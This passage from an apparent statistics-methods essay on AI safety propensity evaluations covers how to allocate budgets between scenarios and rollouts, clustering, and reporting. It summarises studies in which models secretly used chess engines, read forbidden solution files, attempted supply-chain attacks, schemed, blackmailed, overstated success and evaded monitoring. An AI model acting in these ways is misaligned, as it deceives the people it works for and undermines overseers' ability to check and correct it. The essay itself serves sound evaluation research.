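The gap between the best models and the two worst is therefore real for scenarios of this kind. It would remain statistically significant even after a strict correction for the 190 possible pairs among 20 models, at least for GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7. The order within the leading group is much less certain. Faisal notes that the seven lowest scores all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, but another 25 scenarios could easily change whether all seven score below Gemini 4 Neon.

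A paired analysis might resolve some of the uncertain comparisons, since all the models faced the same scenarios. The best candidate is the comparison between Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 5, because a 10-point gap would be significant if Claude Opus 5 cheated occasionally in many scenarios rather than constantly in a few.

### The same model in a different scenario

The most extreme change in a published rate comes from chess. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to play against a strong chess program. The instructions said that the test measured "your ability" to play, and Astra secretly used a chess engine in 20 of 20 games. Hoang then linked the phrase to a definition of one's own ability as relying on one's own knowledge and reasoning. Astra used an engine in 0 of the 5 games that followed and lost all of them.

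Five games are enough to establish this difference. If the definition had no effect, the chance that the only five honest games out of 25 would be the five with the definition is 1 in 53,130. Hoang also looked for the shortest wording that worked, by trying 41 versions three times each and then playing ten new games with each of the five most promising. Engine use was 0 of 10 with three of them, 1 of 10 with another and 3 of 10 with the last. The search did not bias these rates, because the final games were new. But Hoang selected these five wordings for success, so the average over all 41 versions would be a better guide to wordings in general.

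Hoang concludes that the original result is weaker evidence of a model knowingly breaking a rule, because Astra might reasonably have counted available tools as part of its ability. In a comment on the post, Brendan Long objects that a system which needs such exact wording is dangerous, since a user has to know in advance what it will do. Both points are sound, and they concern different estimands. The original instructions test whether the model infers an unstated rule and the revised ones test whether it follows a stated rule, so the rates of 100% and 0% can both be correct.

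The setup affects the result even when the rule stays vague. echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking* found engine use in 3 of 10 games under its own baseline instructions, compared with 18 of 20 in an earlier published study. A reader who knew only one of these experiments could estimate that the model cheats in 30%, 90% or 100% of chess games.

Other studies have changed a single detail and found effects nearly as large. *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents* (Hopman et al., 2026) found little scheming in realistic settings. Instructions that encouraged the model to pursue goals aggressively could raise the rate, but removing a single tool cut it from 59% to 3%. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites a similar fall on a coding benchmark, from 54% to 9%, when agents could stop and report a problem instead of finishing.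 *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* (Gooding) gives earlier AISI figures for that model of 60 in 499 samples, compared with 2 in 500 when the instructions prohibited internet access.

| Source | What changed | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoang | Definition of "your own ability" | 20 of 20 | 0 of 5 |
| Hopman and colleagues | One tool removed | 59% | 3% |
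| *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* | Option to stop and report | 54% | 9% |
| Gooding | Explicit ban on internet access | 60 of 499 | 2 of 500 |
| Constantin | Plainer statement of what was out of scope | 26 of 50 | 4 of 49 |
| Vaid | Different programming problem | 30% | 0 of 3,055 |

Researchers chose most of these changes because they expected a large effect, so the table does not show how much a typical rewording matters. The table does show that one model's rate can vary as much across scenarios as Gray Swan's scores vary across 20 models. The choice of questions has a similar effect on simpler tests. Nadaf notes that the researchers who discovered the effect of narrow bad training found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in 6% on 48 preregistered questions. Nadaf therefore reports every rate with the set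 of questions used.

### Comparisons within the same tasks

Having few tasks makes comparisons less uncertain than rates when both conditions share the same tasks, and Vaid's main result is such a comparison. Agents saw a record of their teammates' work, and Vaid varied whether it included a cheat that the automatic grader had accepted. For GPT-5.6 Terra, one accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 17% to 58%. Each condition had 78 agents, six per problem, so there were 13 problems. Even if the effect varied between problems with a standard deviation of 40 points, its standard error would be about 11 points, less than a third of the 41-point increase.

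Vaid's statistical model is less conservative than this. It gives each problem its own baseline rate of cheating but assumes that an accepted cheat has the same effect on the odds on every problem. That is adequate for the tested problems but understates the uncertainty for new ones. The main effects are large enough that this makes little difference.

The same paper's evidence for some smaller effects is weaker. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in networks where an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of each other. All the agents in a network share its layout, so the sample size for this comparison is a few networks, though each contains hundreds of agents. Vaid acknowledges that the design had little power to detect such a difference.

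The ranking of models is also hard to generalize. In Vaid's study, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 attempts where it could see an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test every time. Vaid mentions a study by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, but that study used different model versions and tasks. If Vaid's 84 attempts covered 14 problems, the upper bound on the share of problems where Claude Opus 5.5 would cheat is about 19%.

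In a follow-up with GPT-6 Astra, AISI stated more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope, and tested this on the ten scenarios most likely to trigger attacks. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Scenarios chosen for their high rates tend to have lower rates on a repeat test, because some of them ranked high by luck. If AISI used the same 50 runs to choose the scenarios, part of the fall would have happened with no change in wording. But luck in the selection can't explain the whole fall, because even at the overall rate of 29.2%, the 49 new runs would have included about 14 attacks instead of 4. Nor can one unusual scenario explain it, because with five runs per scenario, a fall of 22 attacks must have come from at least five of the ten.

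The overall rate of 29.2% is harder to interpret. A language model simulated every scenario, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and always received the same automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. A human who answered "no" might have prevented many of the attacks. Because the reply was the same in every scenario, even an error bar calculated by scenario would not reflect its effect.

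Unlike most propensity studies, Kouremetis's study ran each model only once on each task under each set of instructions. The strictest instructions, which listed prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, reduced average cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Each average covers 506 runs, but the models all attempted the same 23 tasks, so the estimates are less precise than they would be with 506 independent runs. The fall is still large enough to be convincing if it was spread over many tasks.

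Kouremetis also reports that stricter instructions increased cheating in four of the 22 models, but this finding is much weaker. Each model had only 23 runs per condition, so chance could easily triple the number of cheating cases from one to three. With 22 models, a few such increases are likely even if the instructions don't make any model cheat more.

Nadaf's central comparison clearly holds when results are counted by scenario. Blocking a particular pattern of activity inside the model during training lowered the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero across all 83 prompts, while blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. The main limit is that every measurement comes from one 14-billion-parameter model, and extra prompts provide no information about other models.

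### Existence claims and the dispute over scheming

Showing that a behaviour occurs does not require counting scenarios. AISI's July finding that every tested model sometimes cheated is a claim of this kind about each model, and the main risk to it is false alarms from the automated monitor. AISI also found no clear relationship between a model's capability and its rate of cheating, but this finding concerns rates, so it depends on which tasks AISI used. The July incident is even stronger evidence that such behaviour can happen outside a simulation, although 122 attempts at two challenges provide little evidence of how often it happens elsewhere.

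Critics argue that researchers and readers have concluded too much from such demonstrations. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. It argues that the ape researchers attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied on striking anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. It argues that scheming research risks the same mistakes and needs better control conditions, clearer hypotheses and more careful language about what models "want".

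Part of this criticism is about sampling. An ape's one apt combination of signs is less impressive once its nonsensical combinations are also counted. Similarly, a scenario that produces blackmail is hard to interpret without seeing the drafts of the scenario that didn't produce it, or a version that removes the supposed motive. Running more rollouts of the same scenario doesn't reduce either problem.

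Defenders can reply that these studies never set out to estimate a general rate. Meinke and colleagues claimed only that models were capable of scheming. Lynch and colleagues said that they deliberately left models few options in their scenarios and knew of no such cases in real deployments. This reply answers the objection about frequency, but not the one about motive. A model might blackmail an executive because it is trying to avoid replacement, or because the details of the story make blackmail the obvious next event, and a high rate in one scenario is consistent with both explanations.

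Later research has addressed the call for controls more directly. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), a collaboration between Apollo and OpenAI, used 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Training o3 against covert behaviour reduced the rate of that behaviour from 13% to 0.4%. *SchemeArena* (2026) builds its scenarios from separate factors, so researchers can vary one at a time. It also distinguishes voluntary scheming from the ability to scheme when given guidance. Hopman and colleagues vary features of both the agent and its surroundings. They found that scheming is rare in realistic settings and, where it does occur, sensitive to small details. This supports the critics on general rates, but also the original claim that some conditions produce the behaviour reliably.

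OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. It added this warning six days after publishing the card, as part of a longer account of the limits of its alignment tests.

### Rates from real use

Researchers can estimate how often agents misbehave at work by sampling real sessions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding agent sessions, some from a public data set and some from the research group Transluce's own traffic. About 2% of sessions contained severe cases of overstating success, and about 2% contained severe cases of evading monitoring. Nobody designed these sessions to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates show how often it occurred in ordinary use by the people and projects in the sample.

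If the sessions were independent, a rate of 2% would have a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. But sessions are also clustered, because one developer may contribute dozens from the same project with the same instructions. The two collections may also differ from each other, and neither is a random sample of everyone who uses coding agents. An error bar for a wider claim would have to be based on the number of developers or projects.

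## Dividing a budget between scenarios and rollouts

An evaluator planning a study can spend money on writing more scenarios or on running each one more often. Survey statisticians solved the same problem for interviewers, who could either travel to more villages or question more households in each. In the running example, their solution replaces five scenarios of 200 rollouts each with 14 scenarios of seven rollouts each, for the same cost.

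### The best number of rollouts per scenario

Let c_s be the cost of producing a scenario and c_r the cost of a rollout. A study with k scenarios and m rollouts of each costs k(c_s + m·c_r), and the variance of its average rate is σ_b²/k + σ_w²/(km). When we multiply the two, k cancels out:

cost × variance = (c_s + m·c_r)(σ_b² + σ_w²/m)

= c_s·σ_b² + c_r·σ_w² + m·c_r·σ_b² + c_s·σ_w²/m

The value of m that minimizes this product gives the lowest variance for any budget. The first two terms don't depend on m. The third grows with m and the fourth shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

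m* = √[(c_s/c_r) × σ_w²/σ_b²] = √[(c_s/c_r) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

In *Cost model for an income and expenditure survey*, a chapter of a United Nations handbook, Pettersson and Sisouphanthong credit this formula to Kish, who also introduced the design effect.

If a scenario costs as much as 100 rollouts and ρ = 0.62, m* is √(100 × 0.38/0.62), or about 8. At that price, the original study cost as much as 5 × 100 + 1,000 = 1,500 rollouts. The table shows other ways to spend the same budget.

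| Rollouts per scenario | Scenarios | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 14 | 11.1 |
| 7 | 14 | 10.6 |
| 20 | 12 | 11.1 |
| 50 | 10 | 12.1 |
| 100 | 7 | 14.4 |
| 200 | 5 | 17.0 |

Seven rollouts per scenario do slightly better than eight here because eight would leave money for only 13 scenarios. With 14 scenarios, the t multiplier also falls from 2.78 to 2.16, so the confidence interval narrows by a larger proportion than the standard error, from 47 points on each side to 23.

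The standard error hardly changes between three and 20 rollouts per scenario, so a rough guess at the costs is good enough. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* found the same in a medical example. The formula recommended 3.74 measurements per patient, and taking three or five instead of four raised the cost of the study by only 2% to 3%. But 200 rollouts is far outside the range where the number hardly matters, and would be the best choice only if a scenario cost as much as 65,000 rollouts.

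In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) collected 2,225 rollouts of coding agents for about $2,500, or $1.12 each. At that price, if a scenario takes a day of a researcher's time at $500 a day, it costs as much as about 450 rollouts, and m* is about 17. The cost of a scenario should include the drafts that the evaluator abandoned. A new scenario may also cost nothing beyond the rollout itself. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) shows that one response per prompt is then best, whatever the variances are, as long as prompts differ at all.

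The best m also depends on ρ. With a cost ratio of 100, the best m is 15 when ρ is 0.3 and 30 when ρ is 0.1. Household surveys usually have a smaller ρ, so more interviews per cluster are worthwhile. *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys* (Aliaga and Ren, 2006) calculates the best number of women to interview per district in eight countries. The number ranged from 13 in Jordan and Haiti to 47 in Togo, where ρ was only 0.023 and adding a district cost as much as 52 interviews.

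Pettersson and Sisouphanthong warn that the formula is only a crude guide, because costs and ρ are both uncertain and each variable in a survey has its own ρ. A propensity evaluation that scores several behaviours in the same rollouts has the same problem. Their example is a 2002 survey in Laos that interviewed 15 households per village, when eight or nine would have been best for many of the urban estimates. The urban design was still fairly efficient, at 82% to 94% of the best design's efficiency for ρ between 0.05 and 0.10.

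### Estimating ρ before the study

To use the formula, the evaluator needs a value of ρ before collecting data. Qiu recommends taking it from earlier results on the same test, or from a pilot study with at least 15 independent sources of problems. On the maths benchmark GSM-Symbolic, pilots with 15 source questions predicted how much concentrating the problems on few templates would increase the spread of scores, with errors mostly between −11% and +16%. With six source questions, errors ranged from −38% to +20%.

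A pilot can use more model calls than it saves. Qiu's pilot took 2,560 calls, while one full evaluation took 1,600, so the pilot was worthwhile only if many later evaluations could reuse the result. Using results from earlier evaluations requires no new calls, and on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, results from three previous systems predicted the spread for a typical new system nearly as well as results from ten.

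The two benchmarks also show that the best way to divide a budget depends heavily on ρ. Problems from the same GSM-Symbolic template had a ρ of 0.74, and doubling the number of problems per template from five to ten reduced the standard deviation of the score by only about 2%. Tasks from the same SWE-bench software project had a ρ of about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn at random.

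### When many rollouts are still right

The formula minimizes the error of an average over a population of scenarios. An evaluator with a different aim, such as detecting rare misbehaviour in a particular scenario, needs a different design. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs of a scenario, the evaluator has only a 7% chance of seeing it in seven rollouts, but an 87% chance in 200. The formula also gives a large number of rollouts per scenario when rates are low everywhere. In the earlier example where half the scenarios had a rate of 1% and half a rate of 3%, ρ was 0.005, so m* is about 140. If a behaviour is rare on average because only a few scenarios provoke it, ρ is high and the evaluator needs more scenarios instead.

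Comparing two conditions within one scenario also takes many rollouts. For an 80% chance of detecting that a new instruction lowers misbehaviour in scenario B from 40% to 30%, the evaluator needs about 350 rollouts with the instruction and 350 without it. In a comparison across many scenarios, σ_b² is the variance of the instruction's effect instead of the variance of the rates. If the effects have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the best design at the same costs as before uses about 30 rollouts per condition in each scenario.

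An evaluator may also want each scenario's own rate, for example to decide which situations need extra safeguards. Measuring scenario B's rate to within 5 points takes about 370 rollouts. With only seven rollouts, the margin would be about 36 points.

If the claim concerns only the tested scenarios, the evaluator can reduce the standard error by running scenarios with more variable results more often. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, recommends Neyman allocation, which gives each question a share of the budget proportional to the standard deviation of its results. Of 1,000 rollouts across the five scenarios, A would get 244, B 398, C 244, D 114 and E none. The standard error for the fixed-scenario claim would fall from 0.94 points under equal allocation to 0.78.

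The standard deviations are unknown at first, so the paper's method runs every question a few times to estimate them, then divides the remaining budget. This can go wrong when misbehaviour is rare. Scenario D has a true misbehaviour rate of 2%, so there is an 82% chance that ten initial rollouts would show no misbehaviour. Its estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and it would receive no further rollouts.

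### Why rewordings are not new scenarios

Evaluators often try to increase their number of scenarios cheaply by rewording the ones they have. Suppose that each of k situations comes in v wordings and the evaluator runs each wording r times. The variance now has three levels:

Var = σ_s²/k + σ_v²/(kv) + σ_w²/(kvr)

Here σ_s² is the variance between situations and σ_v² is the variance between wordings of the same situation. Extra wordings reduce the second and third terms, but only extra situations reduce the first.

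Suppose that 90% of the between-scenario variance of 0.144 lies between situations and 10% between wordings. If the evaluator writes 20 wordings for each of the five situations and runs each wording ten times, the standard error falls from 17.0 points to 16.2. An evaluator who treated the 100 wordings as independent scenarios would report a standard error of 3.9 points.

Wordings matter more if they have a large effect on behaviour. If the variance were split evenly between situations and wordings, four wordings per situation would lower the standard error to 13.4 points and 20 would lower it to 12.3, but no number of wordings could lower it below 12.0. Renaming a single tool nearly quadrupled the rate in the study by Sehwag and colleagues. Testing a few wordings per scenario is an easy way to check that a result doesn't depend on one phrase.

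*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applied this reasoning to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, including 8% from differences between subject categories. The best plan was to spend the budget on new questions until all 200 available were in use, and only then on new wordings. This plan roughly halved the error.

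### Crossing factors systematically

Evaluators can produce many different scenarios by listing the features a scenario can have and combining them. *SchemeArena* combined 28 categories of software tools, ten kinds of long-term goal and four kinds of harm, such as inserting security vulnerabilities or copying the model to another machine. Three language models wrote scenarios from these combinations, and 400 of them became the benchmark.

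The researchers then ran the same 400 scenarios in seven setups that differed in whether the agent had a long-term goal, was under pressure, received hints about how to scheme, or was under observation. With none of these features, the agents schemed in 22% to 32% of scenarios. Pressure alone added 2 to 8 percentage points. A long-term goal alone raised the rates to between 74% and 81%. The effect of goals is far too large to be explained by the choice of scenarios.

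The rates themselves are less reliable. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least one of four models schemed in it when given a goal and a light hint, so the rates come from scenarios selected for scheming. They checked their automated monitor against human labels and found 83.03% accuracy, 83.03% precision and 100% recall. All three figures can be true only if the monitor also flagged every trajectory in the sample that people had judged harmless. These false alarms may have inflated the baseline rates, and adding scenarios would not correct that.

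Scenarios built from shared features are not fully independent either. If the 400 scenarios were divided equally among the ten kinds of goal, and results from scenarios with the same kind of goal had a correlation of 0.1, the 400 would provide about as much information as 82 independent scenarios. The benchmark's intervals come from resampling individual scenarios, which ignores any such correlation. The design records each scenario's features, so an analyst can check for correlation by adding a random effect for each feature.

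### Letting a model write the scenarios

Anthropic has released two tools that automate much of the work. In Petri, a person describes a scenario in a short "seed instruction", and an auditor model plays the user and simulates the tools. Another model judges the transcript. Bloom starts from a description of one behaviour and writes the scenarios too. Anthropic has since combined the two and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software.

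Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 seed instructions once with each of two auditor models and had three judges score every transcript. This produced 1,086 scores for each tested model from only 181 seeds. The design favours varied scenarios over repeated rollouts, as the allocation formula recommends when ρ is high. However, Anthropic cautions that the absolute scores depend on how many seeds could plausibly elicit each behaviour, which it calls "largely arbitrary". The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often a behaviour occurs.

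*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models for four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage when instructed. For each model and behaviour, it generated three suites of 100 rollouts, and the error bars show the standard deviation across the three. Each suite had newly generated scenarios, so the error bars reflect the choice of scenarios as well as the randomness of rollouts. The four evaluations took a few days to design and generate.

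But Claude Opus 4.1 wrote and acted out the scenarios in every suite, so the error bars do not reflect how much results depend on the author model. Gupta and colleagues found that the choice of author model can matter a great deal. When they asked several models to write questions for testing political bias, GPT-5's were mostly neutral, while Grok 4's leaned towards the Democrats more than any other model's. In another test, four auditor models acted out the same scenarios with a target instructed to become ever more cheerful. On a ten-point scale, the target scored about six points above a normal model with most of the auditors, but only one point above it with GPT-5. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) also found that what an auditor elicits can depend on the background material it receives.

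All the scenarios from one author model form a cluster. The variance between authors adds a term to the formula, σ_a² divided by the number of authors. With a single author, this term stays the same however many scenarios the model writes. Using several author models reduces the term and lets the evaluator estimate the variance between authors.

The tools' settings also make it easy to mistake variants for scenarios. With Bloom's "diversity" setting at 0.2, a suite of 50 evaluations consists of ten scenarios and four altered copies of each. In the newer version described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, five scenarios with two variations each count as 15 evaluations. One built-in variation, called "noise", changes only a minor detail such as the name of the user or a tool. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) used rewording for a narrower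 purpose, adding 12 rephrased versions to 12 of Petri's seeds so that the results would depend less on exact wording.

Some researchers generate the scenarios once and reuse them. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), the researchers asked GPT-5.4-mini for 40 self-preservation scenarios, received 36 valid ones and used those for every model they compared. To estimate the audit's noise, they ran one model on the 36 scenarios three times, which captures variation between rollouts but not between scenarios.

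### Adapting existing tasks

An evaluator can also add an opportunity to misbehave to existing tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) introduced this method with text-based games, and Roth and colleagues applied it to the 89 tasks of Terminal Bench, which tests agents on programming and other computer work. A script added a folder with the solution and test files to each task, along with a note saying not to explore the folder. Software recorded any access to the planted files, so the study needed no judge model.

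The conversion takes almost no resources per task, so the team ran each of the five agents only once per task under each of five sets of instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened the forbidden files in 34.5% of tasks with the original instructions, in 15.9% after a vague warning against hacking and in none when the instructions prohibited reading the folder. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 47.7%, 59.8% and 16.3%. Gemini's 12-point increase after the vague warning could be due to chance, since its standard error is about 7.5 points if we ignore the pairing of tasks.

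The 89 tasks require different work, but they all use the same temptation, the same folder with the same note. The results support a claim about how often agents open such a folder across many kinds of work, not about how often they cheat in general. Roth and colleagues tested whether the results generalize by running four of the agents on two other cheating benchmarks. The agents cheated in 78% to 100% of tasks on ImpossibleBench and in at most 2% on EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four in the folder test but least often on ImpossibleBench. If the unit of analysis is the kind of temptation, each of these benchmarks is close to a single observation.

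### Drawing situations from real use

The most direct way to get representative scenarios is to sample them from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took users' conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, cut each off after a randomly chosen user message and had a new model write the next reply. Automated graders checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the team ran the same graders on its real conversations to test the predictions. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

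Each conversation provides a new situation and a single rollout, so the sample is much less clustered than a hand-built evaluation, although several conversations may come from one user. When a misbehaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the categories where the two methods could be compared, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's standard test of difficult prompts. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

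But large samples did not prevent large errors. For one form of reward hacking, the team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. The largest errors arose mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one, for instance in how tools behaved. Without this mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The simulation was also no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, mainly because many rates had barely changed.

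The results apply to the conversations the team could sample, which excluded those with attachments and those from business customers, the coding product Codex and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. Real conversations also contain few high-stakes opportunities for sabotage or blackmail, so estimating those risks still requires constructed scenarios. Williams and colleagues obtained weaker but informative predictions from a public collection of chats that outside researchers could use.

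### Stopping early

Evaluators can decide how many rollouts to run as results come in. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, presents AISI's software for ending an evaluation once its estimates are precise enough. After each new batch of results, the software updates a Bayesian estimate for each test item and for the whole group of items. It stops running an item when that item's credible interval is narrower than a limit the user sets, and stops the group when the interval for the group's average is narrow enough. The saved rollouts can then go to items whose results are still uncertain.

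A scenario with a rate near 50% needs far more rollouts than one near 0% or 100%. Suppose that each scenario starts with a flat prior and stops once its 97% credible interval is at most 10 points wide. Scenario B would need about 450 rollouts, while scenario E could stop after about 40 if none showed misbehaviour. To avoid missing rare events, the software multiplies the interval's width by five when the estimated rate is below 1%, which would keep scenario E running for about 200 rollouts. This safeguard applies only near zero, so evaluators need to score misbehaviour as 1 and good behaviour as 0. With the opposite coding, rare misbehaviour would appear as a rate near 100%, and the software would not widen the interval.

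Pilditch tested the method on nine combinations of score type and performance level, each with about 200 items and ten runs per item. The method would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs, or 81% on average. On a scale from 0 to 1, the final scores differed from those of the full runs by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most. The tests covered mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing. None had a rate low enough to trigger the safeguard, which Pilditch tested separately.

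With few scenarios, the interval for the population average may never become narrow enough, so the software also stops when the interval is no longer shrinking. An evaluator making a claim about the population should then start writing new scenarios.

### What a report should state

The table extends Kaur's template for clean results to any propensity evaluation, with entries for the running example.

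| Item | Entry for the running example |
|---|---|
| Scenarios (k) | 5 |
| Rollouts per scenario (m) | 200, with one wording of each scenario |
| Misbehaviour in each scenario | 180, 80, 20, 4 and 0 of 200 |
| Intraclass correlation (ρ) | 0.62, with a 95% interval of 0.37 to 0.93 |
| Unit of analysis | Scenario, for a claim about similar scenarios |
| Average rate and 95% interval | 28.4%, with an interval of 4% to 80% |
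| Interval method | Clustered standard error, t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, log-odds scale |

If the scenarios have variants or share an environment or author model, the report should also give the numbers of variants, environments and author models. For generated scenarios, Gupta and colleagues advise publishing the full configuration file with the results, because the same tool produces different scenarios under different settings.

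The counts for each scenario are the most useful item to report, because readers can use them to calculate ρ and their own interval, or to weight the scenarios differently. They also take up little space. The complete table for a test like Gray Swan's, with 25 scenarios and 20 models, would have 500 entries.
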